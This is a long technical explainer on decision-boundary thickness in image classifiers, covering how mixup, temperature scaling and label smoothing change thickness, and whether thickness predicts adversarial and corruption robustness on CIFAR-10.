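The requirement that scores be at least 1 does much of the work. The weights (0.1, 0.995) have length 1, so their band is as wide as that of w*, yet they are tilted by 84 degrees. They classify both points correctly but with only 52.5% confidence, and T(1) leaves them out for that reason. (If we measured thickness on segments starting from the two points, we would get just 0.1, because the points lie deep inside the band.)

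More importantly, T(u) bounds only the worst case among linear separators, and training need not end up near it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit, while their direction converges to that of w*. The weights keep growing because, once every training point is on the correct side, longer weights always lower the loss. As the scores rise, almost all of the remaining loss comes from the points nearest the boundary, so further updates turn the weights towards the maximum-margin direction.

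In the example with two points, gradient descent changes only the first weight, because both points lie on the first axis. Suppose it starts from weights (1, 3) and has reached (6, 3) some time later:

| Weights | Thickness | T(u), the worst case | Actual cosine with w* | Distance from points to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| (6, 3) | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

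The boundary is now less than half as thick, and the worst-case tilt is larger. But the actual tilt has shrunk from 72 to 27 degrees, and an attacker has to move an input almost three times as far. So a thinner boundary can be more robust, even in the setting of the proposition.

This happens slowly because the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Late in training, halving the thickness requires squaring the number of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which restates the theorem, describes late training as a period when the norm of the weights grows and their direction slowly rotates towards the maximum-margin solution. The theorem covers plain gradient descent without weight decay. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam lead to different directions, and that with fixed regularization the solution is generally not the maximum-margin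 one.

Yang and colleagues also measured tilt against the SVM instead of the nearest-centroid classifier that Tanay and Griffin had used, which assigns an input to the class whose average is closer. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose class 1 has points at (1, 0) and (1, 4), and class −1 has points at (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). The SVM weights are (1, 0), but the line between the class averages runs in the direction (1, 2), so the SVM has no tilt by the new measure and a tilt of 63 degrees by the old one.

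Tanay and Griffin's experiments with SVMs are in some ways better evidence for a link with thickness than the proposition, because they used trained classifiers. Strong regularization, which keeps the weights short and the band wide, moved the classifier towards the nearest-centroid one. With very weak regularization, the boundary tilted along directions of low variance to fit the training data, and strong adversarial examples appeared.

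There is no corresponding theorem for neural networks, but Yang and colleagues measured the cosine between the direction in which the confidence gap changes fastest and the line between two random training images, averaged over 6,400 pairs. In adversarially trained networks, thicker boundaries went with higher cosines, meaning less tilt. This result is only a correlation, and because the cosine is averaged over typical directions, it serves a different purpose from T(u).

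Yang and colleagues also built a toy dataset to show how a thin boundary can appear. It consists of 81 small squares of points in a chessboard pattern, padded with noise to 100 dimensions. A network learned the chessboard and had a robust boundary. They then moved each square slightly up or down in a third dimension. When the shift was large enough, the network switched abruptly to a boundary that used the third dimension, even though the shift was only 0.05 and neighbouring squares were 0.6 apart.

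### Why a linear change of confidence is optimal

The fourth result is that a linear change of confidence along a segment maximises thickness in a particular sense. Mixup trains a network to produce this linear change.

The linear classifier cannot maximise thickness for every range of gaps. Another classifier could keep the gap between 0 and 0.75 along nearly the whole segment, which would make its thickness very large for that range but leave hardly any of the segment for other gaps. Yang and colleagues therefore fix a whole number c greater than 1 and judge a classifier by its minimum thickness over all ranges of width 1/c between −1 and 1. The theorem states that no classifier has a larger minimum thickness than the linear one.

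We can prove this by counting. Take c = 2, so that the ranges are 0.5 wide, and cut the interval from −1 to 1 into four bands of that width. The shares of the segment that fall into the four bands add up to at most 100%, so at least one band gets 25% or less. A linear change gives every range of width 0.5 exactly 25%, wherever it lies, and so nothing can beat it. For other values of c there are 2c bands, and the limit is 1/(2c). Here is how three classifiers compare:

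| Gap | −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Steep at the boundary | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| Flat at the boundary | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |

The last classifier has the thickest boundary if we look only at gaps between 0 and 0.5, but it does worse on its outer bands. For a whole dataset, we add up the lengths over all pairs of points from different classes. The same count works, with longer segments given more weight.

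The statement requires ranges of width 1/c, a condition that the usual range from 0 to 0.75 does not meet. It is false for ranges of width 0.75. A linear change gives each such range 37.5% of the segment. A classifier whose gap is 0.3 on one half of the segment and −0.3 on the other does better, because every range of width 0.75 between −1 and 1 contains at least one of these two values, so the smallest share is 50%. Yet this classifier is never more than 65% confident and jumps abruptly in the middle of the segment, neither of which is desirable in a thick boundary.

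Even when the width equals 1/c, the linear function is not the only optimal one. Any function that takes every gap value over the same total length is equally good, including one that oscillates evenly between 1 and −1, however close its first boundary is to the image. Yang and colleagues acknowledge these ties but prefer the linear solution, citing Zhang and colleagues for the view that mixup reduces needless oscillation. That preference is sensible, but it does not follow from the theorem, which allows boundaries arbitrarily close to the data.

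### From the theorem to trained networks

The theorem assumes that the network fits the mixup labels exactly on every segment, which Yang and colleagues describe as zero mixup loss. The usual cross-entropy loss can't reach zero, because a label of 70% cat and 30% truck gives a loss of at least 0.61 even if the network predicts exactly those numbers. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proved that when every mixing proportion is equally likely and all C classes are equally common, the average loss is at least (C − 1)/(2C), which is 0.45 for ten classes. Only an exact fit reaches this minimum, so with cross-entropy the theorem's assumption means reaching the minimum rather than zero.

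Mixup sometimes makes an exact fit impossible. Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*, give an example with three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 2, where the outer two belong to one class and the middle one to the other. A blend of the outer points can land on the middle point but carry the outer points' label. When they trained a small network with mostly even blends, it assigned the middle point to the wrong class with 60% probability. When all blending proportions were equally likely, it classified the point correctly.

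Such collisions seem to be rare among photographs. Chidambaram and colleagues found that blended CIFAR-10 images stayed well away from images of other classes, and that mixup networks classified the original training images almost as well as ordinary networks did. The greater obstacle is that the 50,000 training images form 1.25 billion pairs, each with its own segment, so a real network will fit the labels along those segments only roughly.

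Yang and colleagues say it is unclear whether a rough fit still gives the optimal thickness. A fit that is close everywhere would give nearly the optimal thickness. If the gap never differs from the straight line by more than 0.05, a range of width 0.5 covers at least 20% of the segment, compared with 25% for an exact fit. But training lowers the average loss, which can be low even if the errors are large on some parts of the segment.

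A closer fit can also lower test accuracy. When Liu and colleagues trained networks with mixup on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 passes through the data, without the usual random cropping and flipping, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 passes. It did not fall this way under ordinary training. They attribute the decline to blended images with wrong mixup labels, which the network learns late in training. The best point to stop training may therefore come well before the exact fit that the theorem assumes.

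The restriction to two classes matters less, because the counting argument requires only that the gap lie between −1 and 1, which is true for any number of classes. With more classes, an exact fit still makes the gap linear between two images of different classes.

The theorem covers only segments between data points, but the main experiments measure thickness along attacks. Two normalized CIFAR-10 images are typically dozens of units apart, since each of their 3,072 numbers differs by about one unit. If the gap changes evenly from 1 to −1 over 50 units, moving one unit towards the other image changes it by only 0.04. An attack of size 1.0 can change the classification from cat to dog because it moves in a different direction, and an exact fit to the mixup labels implies nothing about how the gap changes in that direction. Yang and colleagues measured thicker boundaries along attacks in networks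 trained with mixup, but the theorem does not explain this finding.

In one case, mixup thickens the boundary without improving robustness. Chidambaram and colleagues consider linear classifiers on random, normally distributed data with many more dimensions than training points. Their condition requires about 4,700 dimensions for 100 points. With high probability, training with mixup then gives weights that point in the same direction as those from ordinary gradient descent. The two classifiers therefore have the same boundary, so they make the same predictions and fail on the same adversarial examples.

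Their thickness differs, however. Soudry and colleagues' theorem implies that under ordinary training the weights keep growing and the thickness tends to zero. Under mixup, the labels penalise overconfidence on blended points, so the weights settle at a finite length. If the classes are equally common and all mixing proportions are equally likely, the training points score about 3.5 or −3.5. The low-confidence part then makes up 1.95/3.5, or more than half, of each point's distance to the boundary.

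### The missing generalization bound

A generalization bound is a proven limit on how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. Another reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper asked whether thickness has such a bound, as margin does, and considered the theory incomplete without one. Yang and colleagues agreed that a bound would be important and left it to later work. None seems to have appeared since.

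Margin, unlike thickness, has standard generalization bounds. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, combines them with Soudry and colleagues' theorem to explain why linear classifiers trained by gradient descent do well on new data. For linear classifiers, any bound that depends on the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, can be rewritten as a thickness bound, because ‖w‖ equals ln 7 divided by the thickness. This would only give the same bound a new name, and it doesn't work for neural networks, where thickness has no such simple relation to the weights.

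A proven bound may also be too loose to be useful. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) shows that bounds which hold for every data distribution and every training method must be loose in many cases. It gives the example of a linear classifier on a sphere whose margin is small, which makes the bound large, although the classifier does exactly as well on new data as on the training data.

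The closest relative of the missing theorem concerns how much the boundary moves when the training data change. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, retrain a network from scratch on a share η of its m training examples and measure the error ε with which the new boundary reproduces the old one over the whole training set. They prove a bound of the order of

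1/√m + ε + η·log(1/η)

If one can recover a network's boundary from a small part of the data, the network should therefore do about as well on new data as on the training data. The bound depends only on the predicted classes, so rescaling a network's scores changes its thickness but not the bound. The bound applies to ordinary test images and gives no guarantee for images under attack.

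## How thickness can change while every prediction stays the same

Thickness depends on a network's probabilities, whereas an attack's success depends on the network's predictions. A NeurIPS reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper based the most serious objection to the measure on this difference. To the reviewer, thickness seemed more like the slope of the network's confidence between two points than a geometric width. For example, a classifier's confidence could jump from one class to the other like a step, with the classes far apart on either side. Its boundary would have almost no thickness, but its margin would be wide and an attacker would have to change an input a lot to fool it.

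### One boundary at five temperatures

A linear classifier with ‖w‖ = 20 gives a point 0.5 from its boundary a score of 20 × 0.5 = 10, which corresponds to 99.995% confidence. The linear formula gives a boundary thickness of (ln 7)/20, or about 0.10.

Dividing the scores by a temperature of 10 has the same effect as dividing the weights and the constant by 10. ‖w‖ drops to 2, the point's score to 1, and the classifier's confidence to 73%. The confidence gap at the point is now 0.46. Everywhere between the point and the boundary, the gap lies between 0 and 0.75, so the whole distance of 0.5 counts as thickness.

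| Temperature | Score | Confidence | Thickness | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | almost 100% | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 73% | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Changing the temperature varies the thickness by a factor of about 50 but never changes a prediction, so the boundary and every adversarial example stay where they were.

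*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found a similar effect in guard models, which screen text for safety and sometimes change their verdict when a response is paraphrased. Changing the temperature doesn't change the verdicts, but it moves examples between bands of confidence, so it changes the share of verdicts in each band that flip under paraphrasing. Thickness is also measured within a band of confidence, along a line.

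Raising a neural network's temperature far enough makes the gap tiny everywhere, so every point where class i is ahead of class j counts towards the thickness. The thickness then equals its value at β = 1 on the same segments, which Yang and colleagues use to approximate average margin. With two classes, any change of temperature is equivalent to a change of β. For example, doubling the temperature has the same effect as raising β from 0.75 to 0.96. Yang and colleagues found that thickness stops distinguishing more robust from less robust networks as β gets close to 1, so even a modest change of temperature might weaken the measure.

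After reading Yang and colleagues' response, the reviewer accepted that thickness correlates with robustness in their experiments but not that it causes robustness. To show causation, the reviewer wanted a training method that makes networks more robust by directly raising thickness. The alternative was to try to train networks that have thick boundaries but are not robust, and show that this always fails. Changing the temperature can produce such a network without any training, because it can thicken a fragile network's boundary while leaving the network just as fragile.

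Yang and colleagues hoped others would train networks for thickness. But if the training objective rewarded thickness directly, a network could earn that reward by shrinking its scores without moving its boundary. The ordinary training loss would partly counteract this, since it penalises low confidence in the correct class, but the reward would still not be for robustness.

*Position* (2025), which examines how fragile generalization measures are, recommends that a measure track the network's invariances, meaning the changes that don't affect its behaviour. Thickness doesn't meet this requirement because it changes with temperature, as does the probability margin (the probability of the correct class minus the highest other probability). Distance to the boundary stays the same when the temperature changes.

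### What exact distances determine

A point's distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction. So robust accuracy at radius r is the share of test points that the network classifies correctly and that lie farther than r from the boundary, if we count a tie between classes as an error. We have to measure distance in the same norm as the attack, using ℓ∞ distances for ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 distances for ℓ2 attacks.

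Suppose a network misclassifies one of ten test points, and the other nine lie at distances of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2 from the boundary. Its robust accuracy is 60% at a radius of 0.25, 40% at 0.5 and 10% at 1. These distances determine robust accuracy at every radius, but thickness does not. The five classifiers in the table above have the same robust accuracy as one another at every radius, although their thicknesses range from 0.01 to 0.50.

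Two networks can also have the same average distance to the decision boundary but different robust accuracy. If all of one network's points lie at a distance of 0.5, while half of another's lie at 0.1 and half at 0.9, both averages are 0.5, but at a radius of 0.3 the first network has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 50%. The average determines only the area under the curve of robust accuracy against radius, if misclassified points count as distance zero.

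This argument establishes what robustness is but doesn't give us a usable predictor of it. Even if we could compute exact distances for a large network, the distances on test images would be robust accuracy in another form. A predictor is useful if we can measure it without already knowing how robust the network is. Thickness could be useful in this way even though it doesn't determine robustness.

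Temperature can still affect estimates of robust accuracy, because researchers obtain them by running attacks. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and in a computer's finite arithmetic it can become exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack. They divided the scores of a published CIFAR-10 defence by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD each time. At the original scale, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling the scores alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

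*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) used the same trick against a form of adversarial training that gives some training images more weight than others. Multiplying the scores by a constant while crafting the attack reduced accuracy by about 11%. The multiplier had no effect on the final test, where only the order of the scores matters.

Thickness is less exposed to this fault because Yang and colleagues' attack raises the probability of a chosen wrong class. The gradient for that goal persists when the network is very confident in the original class and vanishes only once the network is very confident in the wrong one, by which time the attack has succeeded. With more than two classes, though, temperature can still change the direction of the attack, and therefore the segment used to measure thickness.

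### Why steepness may still be informative

The reviewer also suggested the best reply to the objection by asking whether Yang and colleagues were relying on training to make confidence change less steeply when the data are farther apart. Nobody who trains a network in the ordinary way picks a temperature at random afterwards, so the slope comes from training, which might link it to distance.

The training loss depends on the scores and not on distances in input space, so two networks that reach the same loss on the same images will tend to give them similar scores. If one network's boundary lies twice as far from the images as the other's, its scores fall to zero over twice the distance, so its slope would plausibly be about half as steep.

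For a linear classifier we can write this down. As long as a point's score s is at least 1.95,

thickness = distance × 1.95/s

If two classifiers both give a typical image a score of 10, and their boundaries lie 0.5 and 1.0 away, their thicknesses are 0.10 and 0.19, so thickness ranks them correctly. But if the second classifier's typical score is 25, its thickness is only 0.08, and the ranking reverses. The reply therefore works for networks with similar typical scores, and fails when the scores differ by a larger factor than the distances do.

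Similar training makes similar scores more likely. Kim and colleagues found a strong correlation between thickness and the robust generalization gap among networks that all used standard adversarial training, but not across all training methods. This is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, since networks trained the same way are also similar in many other ways.

*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) provides some direct evidence that scores and distances are connected. It reports a correlation of 0.68 between adversarial robustness and the difference between the two highest scores. The paper uses this difference to separate easy images from hard ones, so the correlation supports the idea that images with a larger difference lie farther from the boundary. But the reply depends on a different claim, that the slope gets gentler from one network to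 another as the distances grow. If scores within one network were exactly proportional to distance, the slope would be the same everywhere, and every image far enough from the boundary would have the same thickness. We could not then use thickness to identify which of those images were the most vulnerable.

### Confidence after adversarial training

The steepness objection matters in practice because typical scores differ between networks. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with networks of the same designs that were not adversarially trained. The adversarially trained networks were generally less confident, both when they were right and when they were wrong, even on clean images. They were consistently less overconfident, meaning less confident in their wrong predictions,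 but not always better calibrated.

If thickness and robustness go together, we would expect robust networks to be less confident. Their lower confidence also helps explain why thickness can distinguish adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones. But a robust network can have a thicker boundary either because the boundary lies farther from the images or because the network's scores are smaller. Comparing robust networks with ordinary ones cannot separate these reasons, and only the more distant boundary makes a network harder to attack.

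Two network designs in the study broke the pattern by having unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training. One normalizes the features inside the network and the weights of its last layer, and the other combines three pretrained networks. So a network's design can lower its confidence without adversarial training, much as a temperature would.

Another exception, in the other direction, was a robust network with learnable activation functions (the simple functions applied between a network's layers). It kept high confidence in its correct predictions on both clean and attacked images. Grabinski and colleagues caution that this is a single network. Still, at a given distance from the boundary, such a network would probably have a thinner boundary than a less confident one, even though it is robust.

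### Label smoothing and apparent robustness

Label smoothing is a more direct test of whether lower confidence makes a classifier more robust. The usual training label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. With K classes and a smoothing factor a, label smoothing changes these values to 1 − a + a/K for the correct class and a/K for every other class. For ten classes and a = 0.9, the correct class gets 0.19 and each of the others gets 0.09.

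*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argued that label smoothing helps against attacks, at least gradient-based ones. Smoothing brings the scores closer together and reduces the difference between their gradients. In a linear approximation, an attack succeeds once its size reaches 1 divided by that difference, so a smaller difference should force the attacker to use a larger perturbation. But the 1 in the numerator stands for the lead of the correct class. If smoothing reduces that lead by the same factor as the gradients, the attacker needs exactly the same perturbation as before, as in the temperature example.

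Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, showed how misleading the effect can be. With ordinary labels, the loss always falls as the correct class's score lead grows. Smoothed labels add a term that rises with the lead, so the loss is lowest at a finite lead. In their CIFAR-10 networks, scores ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing, from −0.55 to 4.5 with a smoothing factor of 0.1, and from −0.08 to 0.7 with a factor of 0.9.

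They then attacked a network trained with a factor of 0.9, without any adversarial training, and compared it with an adversarially trained one. The ℓ∞ limit was 8/255, and the figures are accuracies in percent:

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74 | 86.83 |
| One step | 67.17 | 56.88 |
| PGD-10 | 64.01 | 52.32 |
| PGD-20 | 74.83 | 51.24 |
| MultiTargeted (18 restarts, different target classes) | 25.02 | 50.34 |
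| Improved PGD from AutoAttack | 6.86 | 49.35 |
| ODI (20 restarts from varied starting points) | 0.15 | 49.13 |

The smoothed network looks far more robust than the adversarially trained one under PGD-20, but hardly any of its correct predictions survive the strongest attack. The adversarially trained network's accuracy falls only about two points below its PGD-20 level. Accuracy under PGD rose when the attack took more, shorter steps, which was a warning sign. Fu and colleagues suggest that longer steps help an attack escape from a misleading direction. The smoothed network also failed against adversarial examples that they made on an ordinary network and transferred to it.

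Label smoothing with factor a leaves a difference of 1 − a between the correct class's label and any other. With any factor above 0.25, a network that fits its labels therefore has a confidence gap below 0.75 even at the training images. If the gap then falls steadily towards the boundary, the whole distance counts as thickness, as it did at a temperature of 10. In the unsmoothed network, where the correct class can lead by about 20, only about a tenth of the distance counts by the same calculation. Heavy smoothing could therefore make the boundary up to ten times thicker without moving it. The last row of the table shows that the smoothed network had little robustness.

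Smoothing within adversarial training has mixed results. According to *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), earlier work found that a moderate amount improves robustness and too much reduces it. The paper also combines one-step attacks, large random starting perturbations and label smoothing into a deliberately flawed training method. It shows that smoothing can hide useful gradients from an attack and so inflate measured robustness. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) smoothed only the labels that a classifier had assigned to extra, unlabelled images. This reduced robust accuracy, but the reduction had no clear relation to the amount of smoothing. These results suggest that gentler slopes do not reliably produce robustness.

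### Mixup, calibration and corrupted images

The evidence so far concerns attacks, but Yang and colleagues also link thickness to corruption. Here the useful comparison comes from Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They measured calibration error by sorting predictions into ten bands of confidence, taking the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the differences. They did this for ordinary mixup and for NoisyMix, which blends images' features inside the network, adds noise, and trains the network to give stable outputs. A higher mixing strength makes even blends more common. All figures are percentages:

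| Method | Mixing strength | Clean accuracy | Clean calibration error | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.2 | 95.69 | 2.52 | 76.97 | 10.14 |
| Mixup | 1.0 | 95.69 | 14.70 | 79.16 | 12.57 |
| NoisyMix | 0.2 | 95.59 | 4.48 | 91.49 | 4.17 |
| NoisyMix | 1.0 | 95.27 | 20.39 | 91.45 | 21.17 |

Hu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which strong mixing can improve robustness to corruption but worsen calibration. Ordinary mixup follows this pattern, gaining about two points on corrupted images while its calibration error on clean images becomes much larger. With NoisyMix, the stronger setting gains nothing on corrupted images and makes the calibration error on them five times as high.

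The error at the stronger setting must be mostly underconfidence. A network that is right 95.27% of the time can be overconfident by at most 4.73 points on average, since confidence cannot exceed 100%. The stronger NoisyMix network's average confidence on clean images was therefore at most about 84%, compared with at least 91% at the weaker setting, while robustness to corruption stayed the same.

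Hu and colleagues also moved confidence in the opposite direction by penalizing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In their main NoisyMix experiment, calibration error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 20.76% to 7.77%, while accuracy rose by only 0.25 points. All their results come from a single random seed, so accuracy differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but the changes in calibration are far larger.

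Mixup does not always come with poor calibration. On corrupted images, ordinary training had a calibration error of 17.56%, higher than either mixup setting in the table. Calibration also describes confidence at the images, whereas thickness describes how confidence changes along an attack. Two NoisyMix networks with different average confidence probably also differ in thickness, but confirming this would require measuring their thickness.

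### Rescaling before measuring

The obvious way to test the steepness objection is to make the networks comparably confident before measuring thickness. No published study seems to have done this. It would take very little computation, because it needs only one temperature per network and no retraining.

It would be better to choose temperatures that give all the networks the same typical lead of the top score over the runner-up than to use the usual method, which picks the temperature with the lowest loss on held-out images. The usual method brings average confidence closer to accuracy, so an adversarially trained network that is right 87% of the time would be less confident than an ordinary one that is right 95% of the time, and differences in clean accuracy would affect the comparison. Croce and Hein solved a similar problem for attacks by dividing the lead over the runner-up by the lead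 over the third-highest score, which gives a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled.

For linear classifiers with the same typical score, thickness would be proportional to distance to the boundary. For neural networks, thickness would also depend on how confidence falls along the way, which can be quickly near an image and slowly near the boundary, or the reverse. Rescaling with a single temperature cannot remove these differences in shape. If thickness still predicted robustness better than estimated distance did after rescaling, these differences might explain why.

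## Weight decay, mixup and noise augmentation in ordinary training

Yang and colleagues first tested thickness on networks that had not gone through adversarial training, and measured their robustness on corrupted photographs. They trained several well-known designs of image classifier on CIFAR-10 (ResNets, VGGs and a DenseNet), each in three ways:

| Training | Weight decay | Images and labels |
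|---|---|---|
| Without weight decay | 0 | Ordinary |
| Standard | 0.0005 | Ordinary |
| Mixup | 0.0001 | Blended |

Mixup gave the thickest boundaries, standard training thinner ones, and training without weight decay the thinnest. At the end of training, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C followed the same order in every network tested. The mixup networks were trained with a fifth of the standard weight decay, so weight decay can't explain why their boundaries were thicker than those from standard training.

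The boundaries also became thinner after each drop in the learning rate, which started at 0.1 and fell to a tenth of its value after 100 passes through the data and again after 150. A plausible reason for the thinning is that smaller steps let a network fit the training images more closely, which raises its confidence and makes the slope at the boundary steeper.

These cuts offered a good test of thickness because each one changes only the step size, not the network or the data. Accuracy on clean images normally jumps after a cut, and accuracy on corrupted images may well jump too. If so, robustness would rise just as thickness falls. A reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper suggested reporting test accuracy throughout training, but the published comparison gives accuracy on corrupted images only for the last epoch.

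Yang and colleagues repeated the thickness measurements on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Mixup again thickened the boundary, and leaving out weight decay again thinned it. They did not repeat the tests of accuracy on corrupted images, so the evidence linking thickness to robustness in this comparison comes only from CIFAR-10.

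### What three recipes can show

Three recipes can be ranked in only six ways, so the rankings by thickness and by robustness would agree completely one time in six even if the two were unrelated. Testing more network designs guards against results peculiar to one design, but it doesn't add recipes, and weight decay probably has much the same effect in a VGG as in a ResNet.

The recipes also change much more than thickness. Weight decay and mixup both reduce a network's confidence, so average confidence on the training images would probably rank the three recipes just as well as thickness does. Any other quantity that responds to stronger regularization might do the same.

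Clean accuracy is another possible explanation. A reviewer objected that Yang and colleagues reported it too sparingly, since one method may look more robust than another only because it regularizes the network more or less. In a later experiment, they report that a ResNet-56 had a clean accuracy of 91.8% without weight decay, 94.3% with it and 93.8% with mixup. If the networks in the main comparison were similar, weight decay improved accuracy on clean images too, so some of its gain on corrupted images is to be expected. Mixup's gain is harder to explain this way, because its clean accuracy was slightly below the standard network's 94.3%.

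A harder test would compare training recipes that are more alike. In *NoisyMix*, Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with each of several variants of mixup. Manifold mixup blends values inside the network instead of pixels. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another, and PuzzleMix chooses which parts of the images to combine based on where the important content is.

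| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.3 | 73.8 |
| CutMix | 96.5 | 73.0 |
| Manifold mixup | 95.9 | 77.7 |
| Mixup | 95.8 | 80.4 |
| PuzzleMix | 96.5 | 84.1 |

All four relatives use blended labels, which discourage full confidence, and their clean accuracies lie within 0.7 points of one another, but their accuracies on corrupted images differ by as much as 11 points. If thickness ranked the four correctly by accuracy on corrupted images, neither blended labels nor clean accuracy could easily explain the match. CutMix does no better than standard training on corrupted images, so a thick boundary in a CutMix network would be a clear counterexample to thickness as a measure of robustness. Erichson and colleagues did not include thickness in this comparison, but adding it would take little computation.

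### Training on mislabelled adversarial images

Yang and colleagues also used thickness to explain a puzzling result about adversarial examples. In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and co-workers had shown that a network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from a training set in which every label looks wrong. Yang and colleagues' version of the experiment runs as follows:

1. Train a source network, a ResNet-56, on CIFAR-10.
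2. For each training image, pick a wrong class at random and run an ℓ2 PGD attack towards it, with 100 steps of 0.4 and a limit of 2.0.
3. Label the altered image with the class that the source network now predicts. A picture that any person would call a cat might now carry the label "truck".
4. Train a new network, a ResNet-20, from scratch on these images and labels.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled test images.

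The visible content of the images should not help the new network, since cats appear under every label except "cat". Any accuracy well above the 10% expected from guessing must come from the perturbations. Ilyas and co-workers concluded that the perturbations contain "non-robust features", which are patterns that are correlated with trucks in ordinary photographs but can be added or removed by a small change to the pixels.

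Yang and colleagues trained source networks with the three recipes they had already compared and a fourth that used a low learning rate of 0.003. They ran the experiment eight times for each source network and also took source networks from different points in training. The thicker the source network's boundary, the less accurate the new network was on clean images. They concluded that thick boundaries reduce non-robust features.

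A low score here is a good result for the source network. This is easy to misread because the paper calls the score "generalization accuracy". One of Yang and colleagues' reviewers asked whether the figure meant that mixup did not improve generalization.

Training without weight decay gave the highest score, although that source network reached only 91.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 94.3% for the standard one. The source network's clean accuracy therefore doesn't explain the ranking. This makes the experiment somewhat more informative than the three-recipe comparison, where better networks might have done better at everything.

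A low score shows that the new network learned little from the perturbations, but not that the source network was hard to attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that a thicker boundary may be more complex, so that attacks on it produce relatively random perturbations unrelated to the real classes, but they leave the mechanism to later work. The perturbations could also be uninformative because the attack was poor. The source network's gradients may have been a poor guide for PGD, as they can be in networks trained with smoothed labels. Attacking the same networks with several methods would help to separate these explanations.

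### Noisy mixup

Ordinary mixup makes confidence change gradually between one photograph and another. A corrupted photograph, though, is not a blend of two photographs. Yang and colleagues therefore wanted to thicken the boundary between clean images and altered images in general, and found that pure noise worked well enough as a stand-in for all the alterations. They call the method noisy mixup:

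1. Add an eleventh class, "NONE", to the ten classes of CIFAR-10.
2. Pick two training images, as in mixup.
3. With probability 0.5, replace one of them with an image of pure noise, in which every value is random between 0 and 1. Its label is "NONE".
4. Blend the two images and their labels in the same proportion, and train on the result.

Noisy mixup labels a blend of 70% cat image and 30% noise as 0.7 cat and 0.3 NONE, which trains the network to assign a lower probability to "cat" as the noise increases. Ordinary noise augmentation keeps the full "cat" label however much noise is added.

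Yang and colleagues found that noisy mixup produced thicker boundaries than ordinary mixup. They used 320 images for each measurement and repeated it ten times. The extra NONE class may have contributed directly, because points where a third class leads can count towards thickness. If attacks push images into regions where the network predicts NONE, the measured thickness grows, even if the change from cat to dog is as abrupt as before.

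To find out whether the noise class alone was responsible for the gains in robustness, Yang and colleagues trained a control. It had the same eleventh class, but it blended photographs only with photographs and noise only with noise. They trained ResNet-18 networks with three different learning rates, three times each, and reported the best rate for each method. The transfer attack uses adversarial examples made on another network, a ResNet-110. All figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

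| Test | Mixup | Control: noise class, no blending with photographs | Noisy mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.0 | 95.3 | 94.4 |
| Corrupted images | 78.5 | 82.1 | 83.6 |
| Transfer attack, 8/255 | 46.3 | 55.5 | 78.0 |
| PGD-20, 4/255 | 6.3 | 11.3 | 25.7 |
| PGD-20, 6/255 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 16.2 |
| PGD-20, 8/255 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 11.7 |

On corrupted images, noisy mixup scored 5.1 points higher than mixup. The control scored 3.6 points higher than mixup, about 70% of that improvement, without ever blending noise with a photograph. The remaining 1.5-point difference is probably real, since the standard deviations were 0.9 for the control and 0.3 for noisy mixup, but there were only three runs.

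Under attack, by contrast, the control achieved only about a quarter of noisy mixup's gain with PGD and about 30% with the transfer attack. Yang and colleagues conclude that the extra class can't be solely responsible for the improvement. That is correct, but it understates how much the class helps on corrupted images, which the method was designed to handle.

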